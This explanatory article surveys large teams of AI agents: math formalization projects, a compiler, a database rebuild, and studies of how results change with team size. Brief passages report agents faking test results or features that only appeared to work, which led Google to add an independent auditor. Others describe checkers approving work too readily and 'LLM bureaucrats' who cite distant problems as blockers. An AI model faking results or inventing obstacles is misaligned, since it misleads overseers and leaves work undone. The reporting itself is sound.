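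The same is true of tools. Each tool's description takes up part of the context, and agents with more than about 20 tools often pick the wrong one. An agent that uses a sales database, a marketing system and a messaging service may have over 40, many of them similar. Three specialists with about a dozen tools each make fewer mistakes, as long as the orchestrator sends each request to the right specialist. This advantage may not last, because an agent can now search for a tool when it needs one instead of loading every description in advance.

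Checking is the clearest case for a separate context. An agent checking whether a program works needs the program, a list of requirements and a way to run tests. It doesn't need to know how another agent wrote the program, so little information can be lost in the hand-off. Anthropic reports that this division of labour works consistently well in many fields. Judging whether a design was sensible is harder to separate, since the reviewer may need to know which alternatives the programmer rejected and why.

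A checker also needs specific instructions. If it is told only to judge whether the work is good, it will usually approve it. Even with clearer instructions, it may approve the work after just one or two tests pass. Anthropic therefore recommends telling it to run every test and to try inputs that the program should reject.

Google found another reason to control what agents can see when its agents first produced a complete operating system. They finished suspiciously quickly because they had been reading conversations from earlier attempts, which Google had forgotten to delete. Google cleared the old files and ran the project again with new safeguards. These included an auditor, an agent that took no part in writing the code and checked for faked test results and features that only appeared to work. The Sentinel could not report the project finished until the auditor had checked it.

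## What have the largest agent teams done?

Large agent teams have succeeded most clearly in mathematics and programming, where software can check each piece of work as soon as an agent finishes it. In 2026 they wrote two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, converted a 500-page textbook into checked proofs and built several large programs.

### Fermat's Last Theorem with dozens of agents

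Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages that build on much earlier work. In September 2026, Anthropic published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Mathematicians call this conversion formalization. A formal proof is much longer than an ordinary one because it must include even the obvious steps, and because most of the mathematics it depends on doesn't yet exist in Lean.

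Dozens of agents did the work over 11 days in August, using an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. They produced about 6 billion output tokens and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main public library of Lean proofs. The finished proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician had a five-year grant to do the same job.

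Anthropic reports that only about 7 percent of the final proof, excluding boilerplate code, came from the failed early attempts, in which the agents lost track of the project.

The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng and his collaborators at Columbia University designed. Prove2Me stores every statement in a graph and links it to the smaller statements it follows from. If theorem A follows from B and C, one agent can prove A assuming B and C are true, while two others prove B and C. Statements and proofs are in separate files, so Lean can check the three proofs independently and the agents don't have to edit the same file. If C is too hard to prove directly, any agent can split it into smaller statements.

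An agent looking for work queries the graph for unproved statements that are ready, so it doesn't have to remember what dozens of others have done. Each statement has a description in plain English, which lets agents search for existing results instead of proving them again.

If C is false, the proof of A is useless, so agents usually checked one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes several false statements that the agents caught. On the ninth day, an agent found one, and in less than three hours the team had corrected it and proved the whole branch it belonged to. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma, and a second reviewer found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about.

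The agents were poor at predicting how long the work would take. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three more weeks for a theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening. They had estimated "weeks" for another step, which took two hours and sixteen minutes.

The only mathematics or Lean code people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem, though Peng occasionally told the agents which parts to prioritise. Because Prove2Me checks each statement separately, the project needed a final recheck of the whole proof, including a test for circular reasoning.

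Much smaller teams can use the same platform. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to have agents formalize Vinogradov's three-primes theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### A thousand agents on the same theorem

In November 2026, Anthropic described a second run, in which 1,000 agents formalized the theorem using an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. They finished in 28.7 hours with a third of the output tokens, and their proof was a seventh as long, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026). One agent led the other 999. The prompt told the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear. No researcher directed the work, but software sent the lead 19 messages that gave the time remaining and encouraged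 it to keep going.

This team coordinated through general-purpose tools instead of Prove2Me. Each agent wrote its proofs on its own branch in Git, a system that records and combines changes to files. It then submitted them to a shared main branch, where a grader checked them. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and recorded finished work in an ordinary database, which can handle changes from many users at once.

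The time fell from 11 days to 28.7 hours, a factor of about nine. The second team needed a third as many tokens and wrote them about three times as fast, averaging about 19,400 output tokens a second compared with the first team's 6,300. Divided among 1,000 agents, the second team's rate is roughly 19 tokens a second each, including time spent reading, running Lean and waiting.

If the first team had 50 agents, each averaged about 126 tokens a second. The second team would then have had 20 times as many agents but produced only three times as many tokens a second in total. The model may have run more slowly for each agent, or the helpers may have spent much of their time waiting for Lean or for a task.

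Comparing the two runs doesn't isolate the effect of team size, because the second team had a newer model and a much better starting point. Anthropic gave it 60 statements to prove: the final theorem and 59 milestones. It also supplied the definitions used in those statements, a one-sentence sketch of the classical argument and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. The first team had to write its own intermediate statements, and some of them were false. A few dozen agents with the second team's model and help might also have needed far fewer tokens than the first team.

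The second run's output would cost about $80,000 at the price of $40 per million output tokens listed in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The first run's output would cost about $300,000 at the previous version's higher price. Neither figure includes the text the agents read, which can cost several times as much as the text they write.

### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

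For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company launched an effort on September 1 to solve all the open Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, and some easier ones. It divided the agents into groups and let them communicate within their group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth and others that they can break down, so OpenAI didn't have to guess the answer.

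Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to answer one of the easier questions, which was about the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity (internal friction). OpenAI's researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the large problems, moved agents to it from the others and gave them the Euler solution.

They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they used OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and wrote new prompts based on them. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and had received this guidance. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize the proof in Lean.

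People therefore made some of the decisions, such as where to send more agents, that Anthropic left to a lead agent in the second Fermat run. Partway through, they also switched the agents to a version of the model that had been trained further.

The total of almost 5 million messages covers all the problems that OpenAI tried. For Navier–Stokes alone, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion output tokens, or about 48,000 tokens for every message sent. If 10,000 agents worked the whole time and did all the writing, each sent about 270 messages, or one every 20 minutes, and averaged about 41 tokens a second.

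Together, the team's agents generated about 410,000 tokens a second. By Epoch AI's figures, one rack running Kimi K2.6 could generate tokens almost that fast with short contexts. With 128,000 tokens of input per request and no reuse of the cache, matching the team's speed would take about 40 racks. Even if OpenAI's model needed ten times as much computing power per token as Kimi, the total would be only about 4 percent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

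OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calculated that the 300 billion output tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. Navier–Stokes would account for about $6.5 million of that.

The Euler question took about 5,000 agent-hours, while Navier–Stokes may have taken up to 880,000. The groups differed in size, but also in their prompts and the version of the problem they worked on, so the success of a very large group doesn't show whether its size helped.

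OpenAI started the project after hearing a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. The rumour turned out to be about work on the Euler equations by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the two men's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

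### A textbook in a week

*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents running Claude Opus 4.5 at Meta formalized all 340 main theorems and definitions in a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics in a week. The project used about 30,000 agents, but that counts every short run during the week, such as an attempt to prove one theorem, and far fewer ran at the same time.

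Some agents translated a chapter's definitions and statements into Lean, and others wrote the proofs. Two reviewers then checked each change, one for its mathematical meaning and one for the quality of the code. An agent that found a problem it couldn't solve could describe the problem in a text file in a shared folder, where a maintenance agent would pick it up.

The agents wrote 561 million tokens and read 83 billion, counting text again each time they reread it. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate the total cost at about $100,000, only $14,000 of it for output tokens. The total works out to about $200 a page, which they consider no more than a team of human experts would cost in salaries.

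Much of this work was wasted. Only 3,490 of about 29,700 runs ended with a change to the shared code. Nearly half the runs were reviews, which weren't meant to change the code, but only about a fifth of the others succeeded. Just over half of all tokens went to runs that ended early because of technical failures or restarts.

Another 4,700 runs stopped because they depended on unfinished work. Agents often wrote down such dependencies without being told to, but the software didn't use their notes and kept sending agents to blocked tasks. Gloeckle and colleagues recommend a graph that tracks dependencies, much like the one in Prove2Me. They think the same model could do the job for a third to a tenth of the cost with this and other improvements.

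The shared code could accept only one change at a time. If other changes made a waiting change incompatible, its agent had to revise it and rejoin the queue. Some agents gave up and reported a new problem instead. The system then started more agents to deal with the reports, which made the queue longer.

Agents working on different chapters also defined the same mathematical object three times. One of them wrote a shared definition to replace the three, but for a short time all four existed together. A more complicated object, the Bender–Knuth involution, had two definitions that were both wrong. Agents proved the lemmas that happened to be true under a wrong definition and reported counterexamples to the false ones, but they didn't work out how to correct the definition. Lean can't catch this kind of mistake, because a proof about the wrong object can still be valid.

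When stricter rules required agents to document carefully what was blocking them, some responded by explaining why a distant problem prevented them from working. Gloeckle and colleagues call these agents "LLM bureaucrats". The researchers changed the prompts, roles and review rules a handful of times. They also interrupted the run to have separate agents investigate what was holding up each remaining theorem.

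### Compilers, browsers and databases

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions for a computer. This one has 100,000 lines and can build Linux, a widely used operating system. The team had no orchestrator, so each agent chose its next task and claimed it by creating a small text file.

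This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass. When the agents started compiling Linux, which is one enormous task, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so having 16 agents didn't help.

Carlini solved this by compiling a randomly selected minority of the files in Linux with the agents' compiler and the rest with GCC, an established compiler. If the resulting system failed, the bug had to involve the selected files. With different selections, the agents could find and fix different bugs at the same time.

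The agents' compiler passes 99 percent of most standard test suites, but the programs it produces run more slowly than GCC's, even when all of GCC's optimisations are turned off. It also relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. By the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini could not fully fix this.

Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, used a larger team to build a web browser. The agents wrote over a million lines of code in about a week, and an engineer on the project told Willison that about 2,000 ran at once at the peak. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes the result as almost entirely runnable, with imperfections the company had expected. Lin later called it a proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software". Gloeckle and colleagues note that critics said it relied heavily on existing open-source code.

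Cursor then redesigned its system and tested the old and new versions on the same task, with the same models and time limit. Each version had to recreate SQLite, a common database program, from its 835-page manual, according to Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Cursor gave the agents no internet access and didn't tell them about the tests it would use to grade them. In both versions, planners split up the task and workers wrote the code.

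After four hours, the new teams passed between 73 and 85 percent of the tests, depending on the models, compared with 11 to 77 percent for the old teams. The difference was largest with the model Grok 4.5. The old team made 68,000 changes in its first two hours, about 70 times as many as the new one, but its agents were mostly interfering with each other's work. It had more than 70,000 conflicts between changes before Cursor paused it, while the new team had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. In the old team, 1,173 agents edited the same file.

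Several changes helped reduce these conflicts. The new planners had to make sure that each design question was decided in only one part of the project, and agents recorded their decisions in shared documents. When two workers' changes conflicted, a neutral agent combined them. Workers could also report a file that had grown too large, so that another agent could split it up.

With Claude Fable 5 as the planner, both versions eventually passed every test, but the old version used 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. SQLite's source code is public, so the models may have learned parts of it in training. That wouldn't explain the difference between the versions, since they used the same models.

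The choice of models affected cost more than quality. A team with Claude Opus 4.8 as the planner and a cheaper model for the workers cost $1,339, while one that used GPT-5.5 for everything cost $10,565.

Anthropic has also shown a prototype operating system that Claude Fable 5.2 designed from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents over eight days, according to 余 (2026), in *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？*. The system starts on a laptop and has its own windows, file storage and network drivers. It is more ambitious than the system Google's 93 subagents built, but it is hard to judge its reliability from a demonstration video.

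### The computers that agents work on

Besides the AI chips that run the model, agents need ordinary computers for their tools. Lean takes a lot of memory and processor time, and every agent has to run it repeatedly. Martin reports that when Anthropic's agents shared one machine, the machine reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the runs of that size had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processor time ran out.

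For the team of 1,000, Anthropic gave each agent its own lightweight virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own share of the hardware. Cursor used very large machines for its browser project. According to Anthropic (2026), it later gave each agent in its cloud product a separate virtual machine, because agents on a user's computer compete for its resources.

Extra machines don't help if all the agents still depend on the same files. Meta spread its agents over eight computers with shared storage, and the storage became so slow that some jobs failed. The problem was worst when many agents restarted at once, so the researchers added random delays.

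Cursor had a similar problem with Git, which makes agents wait for one another when they save changes. Its browser team saved about 1,000 changes an hour at the peak. Cursor replaced Git with its own system, which has handled about 1,000 changes a second. A company can solve the engineering problems of machines and storage with money and time, but the agents' changes can still be incompatible, however fast they are saved.

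### What the projects have in common

The table gives the size of the projects with published token counts.

| Project | Agents | Time | Output tokens | Team's output tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 at once | 2 weeks | 140 million | 120 |
| Textbook | 30,000 short runs in total | 1 week | 561 million | 930 |
| Fermat, first run | Dozens | 11 days | 6 billion | 6,300 |
| Fermat, second run | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About 2 billion | 19,400 |
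| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 at once | 88 hours | 130 billion | 410,000 |

The number of agents is a poor guide to how much each one did. The compiler's 16 agents wrote almost 9 million tokens each, while the 1,000 agents in the second Fermat run wrote about 2 million each.

The most successful projects had parts that agents could finish and check separately. The 16 agents working on the compiler duplicated each other's work until Carlini found a way to divide the task, after which the same agents made progress. Anthropic's agents made a similar recovery when they started using Prove2Me.

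These projects also had automatic checks, which let an agent build on another agent's work without reading all of it. Lean checks whether a proof is valid, and test queries check whether a database returns the right answers. The agents that built a fantasy game for Anthropic had no comparable test for fun, and all their games were bad. Even good tests miss some problems, such as the compiler's slowness and the wrong definitions in the textbook project.

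It also helps when agents can tell that a project is finished. Prove2Me's agents could see when no open statements remained under the final theorem. In the textbook project, agents sometimes started proving results that the book only mentioned in passing, and one of these led them into a large theory about counting domino tilings that they didn't need. The browser had no natural end, since a developer can always add another feature.

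### Missing failures and comparisons

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor all sell AI services, so they have little reason to publish projects that fail. Anthropic mentioned its failed attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem when it announced the successful one. Lin says in a footnote that Cursor wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol in the SQLite test but left it out after it went into "runaway spirals".

OpenAI used about 170 billion output tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes, and the only other solution it announced with that result was for the Euler equations. OpenAI moved agents away from the remaining problems within days, so the lack of announced solutions doesn't show that those problems were too hard. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) lists 186 open projects on the platform, including some famous unsolved problems. Nobody can calculate how often such teams succeed without knowing how many large projects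 people have started and abandoned.

None of these projects tested a single agent with the same model, information and number of tokens. Such a test would be slow, because at 35 tokens a second one agent would need almost two years to write as much as the second Fermat team and about 118 years to write as much as the Navier–Stokes team. But a single agent might need to write far less, since it wouldn't have to explain its work to colleagues or resolve conflicts with them. Researchers have compared teams of different sizes under controlled conditions, but only on much smaller tasks.

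## What happens to results as more agents are added?

Adding agents to a task can greatly improve the result, make no difference or make it much worse. In one large set of controlled experiments, small teams scored up to 80.8 percent higher than a single agent at financial research, and up to 70 percent lower at planning tasks that require steps in a fixed order. The largest controlled tests used 128 agents. One team design's results were still improving at that size, but on only one of two tasks.

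### Why the budget matters

A team usually does more computation than a single agent, and it may do better for that reason alone. Suppose one agent writes 10,000 tokens per question and gets 40 percent of the answers right, while five agents write 10,000 tokens each and get 50 percent right. The single agent might also have reached 50 percent with 50,000 tokens, or with five separate attempts and a good way to choose among them. To find out whether teamwork itself helped, researchers have to give both sides the same amount of computation.

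In 2026, Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela of Stanford University tested single agents against teams of agents, using models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 families. According to the website Tandemly, they fixed the number of tokens for reasoning and used five kinds of team. The questions required the models to combine several facts. Single agents did at least as well as the teams overall. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that the teams' apparent advantage came largely from extra computation, with important exceptions.

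Comparing a single agent with a team on an equal budget is the right test for someone with a fixed amount to spend. The test is less useful when the single agent can't use the whole budget well because it answers early or fills up its context. Someone willing to pay ten times as much for a better answer also needs to know whether a larger team can get better results from the extra tokens.

### Small teams on a small budget

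*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. The latest version covers 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The largest gain from using a team was 80.8 percent. The first version, from December 2025, covered 180 combinations and reported a largest gain of 80.9 percent.

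Each team had three agents. In "independent" teams, the agents worked separately and the software joined their answers. "Centralised" teams also had an orchestrator, which checked the results for up to five rounds. In "decentralised" teams, the agents debated for three rounds. "Hybrid" teams had an orchestrator and some direct messages between agents.

The teams and the agents working alone had the same prompts and tools. Kim and colleagues also aimed to give them equal budgets, which averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed.

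| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 35 | 63 (centralised) | 55 (independent) |
| Web research | 32 | 35 (decentralised) | 21 (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63 | 66 (decentralised) | 56 (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 (independent) | 28 (centralised) |
| Software repair | 52 | 51 (hybrid) | 44 (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 35 (hybrid) | 17 (independent) |

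The financial questions were easy to divide among agents. To analyse a merger, one agent could study news and regulation, another could read company filings and a third could assess the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and made little progress on any of them.

The Minecraft tasks were short sequences of steps. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone onto a grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe took a single step and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent was needed. The team spent its tokens on messages instead of planning.

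Independent teams did worst on five of the six tests, partly because they had no step for comparing answers or voting on them. Their results are therefore weak evidence about systems that make many separate attempts and use software tests to pick the best one.

Averaged over all six tests, the other three kinds of team completed between 45 and 48 percent of the tasks, compared with 47 percent for single agents. Adding agents without considering the task would, on average, have improved results very little.

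Kim and colleagues found that more agents were unlikely to help once a single agent could do about 45 percent of the tasks. A stronger agent leaves less room for improvement, while the team still has to spend tokens on coordination. On the software repair and command-line tests, this rule correctly predicted whether teams would help for 94 percent of model-test combinations. But each test had only 20 tasks, so an individual score could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points.

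The rule also has exceptions. On the office tasks, decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents, even though the single agents already completed 63 percent of the tasks. Kim and colleagues published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, which describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal principle. Their full statistical model, which also includes the number of tools and agents, explains only a little over a third of the variation in results.

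A smaller experiment varied the team size from one to nine agents. Teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Centralised teams running the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from having more than five.

Larger teams also took many more turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Kim and colleagues fitted this formula for a team of n agents:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

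"Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems" predicts that ten agents would take about 157 turns, compared with an average of 7 for a single agent. It concludes that when more than three or four agents share a fixed compute budget, each has too little left to reason well.

That limit depends on the small token budget. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, four agents sharing 4,800 tokens could write 1,200 each, or about two pages. The 1,000 agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem wrote about 2 million tokens each. A 500-token message would use over 40% of an agent's budget in the experiment but a negligible part in the Fermat project.

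The budgets may also have been less equal than Kim and colleagues intended. Single agents and centralised teams had almost the same average success rate, 46.6 and 46.3 percent, but single agents had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. By that count, the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. Some of the gain in financial research may therefore come from extra computation. The losses in planning are even more striking if the teams used more tokens.

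### What the error factors measure

People also often quote this study's figures for error amplification, which are 17.2 times for independent teams and 4.4 times for centralised teams. Kim and colleagues define two kinds of error amplification, and these figures don't measure how often a team fails. The 17.2 figure therefore doesn't mean that an independent team makes 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent.

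Task-level error amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Across the six tests, independent teams failed 63.0 percent of the time and single agents 53.4 percent, which gives a factor of about 1.2. For centralised teams, the factor is about 1.0. Kim and colleagues report a typical range of 1.1 to 1.3.

Trace-level error amplification is an estimate of the extra computation caused by coordination failures between agents. Kim and colleagues derive it from the tokens in each run's records. The 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, as are the 7.8 for decentralised teams and the 5.1 for hybrid teams.

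The task failure rate could not have risen by a factor of 17.2 here. Single agents already failed more than half the time, so a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.9 times as often.

The trace-level factor is hard to interpret. It is highest for independent teams, whose agents never communicated and so could not make coordination errors. Kim and colleagues attribute this to these teams having no step that could catch an agent's mistake. They also used one value for each kind of team on all six tests. Once they accounted for their other measurements, the factor alone did not significantly predict success. The task-level factor is a better guide to how often a team will give a wrong result.

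### Keeping the reading short

*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why larger teams do badly. Agents have more to read as the team grows. Useful findings become harder to pick out as partial work of unknown quality accumulates. A larger team is also more likely to have an agent crash, which can stop the team if it depends on that agent.

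The ScaleMAS system has a shared workspace and no orchestrator. An agent can publish a short message about work it has finished, search for messages by content, or open particular messages. For each message it publishes, the agent has to list the earlier messages or documents the message builds on and explain what each contributed. Nobody assigns roles or tasks, and the agents never wait for one another.

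A search returns only a fixed number of messages, however large the team is. ScaleMAS ranks them by this score:

score = relevance + citation weight

Relevance depends on how well a message's words match the search, and the best match scores 1. The citation weight starts at 0. Each time a new message cites an old one, the old one's weight moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1. If that fraction is 0.2, one citation raises the weight to 0.2 and another raises it to 0.36. All the weights shrink a little at every step, so a message falls in the ranking if agents stop citing it. Google's original search engine similarly ranked web pages by the links pointing to them.

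Citations were a useful sign of quality. With eight agents on the web research test, accuracy fell from 60.0 to 40.8 percent when the citation weight was removed from the ranking. Ranking by relevance alone did no better than putting the matching messages in random order.

Qi and colleagues tested ScaleMAS on web research, software repair and algebra proofs checked by Lean. They also created a test in which agents looked for contradictions planted in software manuals. With Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, increasing the team from one agent to 16 raised the web research score from 38.1 to 65.3 percent and the algebra score from 24 to 56 percent. With Claude Sonnet 5, eight agents found 57.5 percent of the planted contradictions in a harder version of that test, compared with 10.6 percent for one agent.

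ScaleMAS also did better than other teams that used a similar amount of computation. On web research with Qwen3.5-9B, eight ScaleMAS agents answered 60 percent of questions correctly, using about 20 million tokens per question. Sixteen agents that all read one shared context used about as many tokens and answered 26 percent correctly. In software repair, four ScaleMAS agents did as well as eight independent agents while using about half as many tokens.

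ScaleMAS had a smaller advantage with Claude Sonnet 5. At about 3.5 million tokens per web research question, eight ScaleMAS agents got 79.8 percent right, eight debating agents got 73 percent, and four independent agents got 72 percent.

Debate scaled especially badly with the small model. Going from two debaters to 16 raised the tokens per question from 5.6 million to 48.5 million, while accuracy stayed between 28 and 32 percent. ScaleMAS agents could reuse what others had found, so eight of them took only 5.4 times as many turns as one. With two agents, 9 percent of the correct answers relied on a document that another agent had found and the answering agent had never opened, and with eight agents, 24 percent did.

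Qi and colleagues tested four agents with and without access to one another's messages, to separate the effect of sharing from the effect of running more agents. The table shows the scores in percent.

| Test | No message store | Each agent sees only its own messages | Agents see all messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 38.0 | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Algebra proofs | 36.0 | 38.0 | 42.0 |
| Software repair | 68.0 | 71.6 | 80.0 |
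| Contradictions | 8.1 | 6.6 | 10.0 |

About half of the improvement in web research came from agents sharing with each other, and the other half came from keeping searchable notes, which an agent can do without a team. A single agent with its own message store scored 38.1 percent, the same as four independent agents without message stores.

ScaleMAS could also tolerate unreliable agents. In one test where each agent had an 80 percent chance of missing any step, eight agents proved 22 percent of the algebra problems, compared with 2 percent for one agent. A rival system with a single orchestrator lost more than half its score when agents missed 20 percent of their steps.

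### From 16 agents to 128

Qi and colleagues ran up to 128 Qwen3.5-9B agents on two of the tests. In algebra, the score reached 56 percent with 16 agents and levelled off just below 60 percent as more were added. Teams that debated did best with 32 agents and got worse beyond that.

On the test with planted contradictions, ScaleMAS's score rose with every doubling of the number of agents, from 29.4 percent with 16 to 50.9 percent with 128. Each set of manuals contained 20 contradictions, so 128 agents found about four more per set than 16 did. The test doesn't penalise false reports, so a larger team may gain partly by reporting more pairs of passages. On the algebra test, where Lean gives no credit for failed proofs, the score hardly improved.

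Kim and colleagues used the same web research test but found an improvement of only 9 percent for the best kind of team. One reason for the difference is that they tried to keep the total token budget fixed as they added agents, while Qi and colleagues let it grow with the team. The size of the budgets also differed, with thousands of tokens per question in one study and millions in the other, though the two counts may not include the same things.

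The ScaleMAS comparisons leave out a single agent that keeps working until it has used as many tokens as a whole team. Each agent stopped when it gave its answer. The experiments are therefore good evidence that sharing a searchable store is better than debating or working separately, but weaker evidence that a large team is better than one persistent agent.

### The fewest tokens per agent

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for the most efficient team size in software development. Their title refers to Frederick Brooks's book *The Mythical Man-Month*, which argues that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Teams of one to 32 agents running a version of Kimi K2 built eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system.

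Wu and colleagues found that the average number of tokens per agent was lowest in teams of about eight agents for seven of the applications and in teams of six for the other. They call the best-scoring team size the "empirical optimal agent population".

But total token use rose with every increase in team size. Eight agents used more tokens than one to build the same application, even though each agent used fewer.

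A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a project needs 64,000 tokens of work, and a team of n agents spends another 1,000 × n² tokens on coordination. The average per agent is:

tokens per agent = 64,000 ÷ n + 1,000 × n

One agent uses 65,000 tokens. Eight agents average 16,000 each, the lowest possible, but use 128,000 in total. The average falls at first only because the team divides the same work among more agents, and it would fall the same way if the extra agents contributed nothing.

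Tokens per agent also don't measure the application's quality or how long it took to build. So the study shows that coordination overhead grew quickly in these teams, but it gives no reason to prefer eight agents to one.

Wu and colleagues also designed a more structured team, modelled on a surgeon with specialised assistants. A coordinator assigned the work, and the specialists rarely communicated directly with each other. On five applications, this team completed 84 percent of the required features, compared with 51 percent for MetaGPT, an older system with fixed roles. The team also used four times as many tokens as MetaGPT and took almost six times as long.

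The structured team completed 85.7 percent of the features, compared with 82.0 percent for Claude Code, the single-agent comparison, and used almost the same number of tokens. The team was slower, averaging 215 seconds compared with 160. Most of that difference came from one application, but having specialists did not save time on the others either.

### The same agents, organised differently

A team may also do better because it has more information. If five agents can search the web and a single agent can't, the team's better answers are weak evidence that teamwork helps. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) tried to keep information equal and change only how the agents were organised.

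In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 forecast the outcomes of 100 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, using five multi-agent set-ups. All the questions were resolved after the model's training data ended, and web search was off. Four of the set-ups used three agents at the same level: an independent group whose forecasts were averaged, a debate, a group that discussed until it agreed, and specialists under an orchestrator. The fifth was a sequence of three stages, each building on the previous one.

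Nechepurenko and Shuvalov scored the forecasts by the square of their error. A 70 percent forecast for an event that happened scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, and lower scores are better. They then divided the average score into three parts:

score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Calibration error is low if events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Resolution is high if the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Someone who gives every question the same average probability can be perfectly calibrated but has no resolution.

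Before the experiment, the researchers predicted how each set-up would affect calibration and resolution. For example, they expected a group that had to agree to lose resolution because its members would give up useful differences of opinion. Three of the five predictions were right, but no difference between any two set-ups was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The researchers calculated that detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 350 forecasts per set-up, and they had 100.

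The differences in token use were much larger. The three-stage sequence used about 3.6 times as many tokens as the independent group, and the orchestrator with specialists used about 3.2 times as many. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov chose not to equalise these totals because they consider the amount of computation part of how a team works. This is reasonable for comparing the cost of running complete systems, but it means that a better forecast from a set-up that used more tokens could be due to the extra tokens.

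The experiment did not include an ordinary single agent or vary the number of agents in each set-up, so it can't show whether a team forecasts better than one agent, or whether 30 agents would forecast better than three.

### The case for a single agent

Many developers build teams of agents because such teams resemble a company. *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, Neubig's 2024 post about lessons from the open-source programming agent OpenHands, argues that one agent with general tools can often do the same job. In his example, a programming team has separate agents for reproducing a bug, finding its source, editing the code and checking the result. If the checking agent needs to search for another file, it can't, because only a different agent has the search tool. The agents also lose information when they summarise their work for one another, and developers have more prompts to maintain.

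Neubig recommended giving one agent the ability to write code, run it and browse the web. He found it harder to give the agent the right instructions for every kind of task. Putting ten agents' prompts into one context costs more and can distract the model. He suggested that software might instead retrieve the instructions relevant to each task.

Two years later, Anthropic recommended a version of this, in which one agent loads "skills" (instructions for particular jobs) and searches for tools when it needs them. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) covers when to move subagents' work back into the main agent. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's work with customers, the single-agent setup often gave better results than either a team of agents or one enormous prompt, and was usually cheaper and faster. One customer found it about twice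 as fast as its earlier team.

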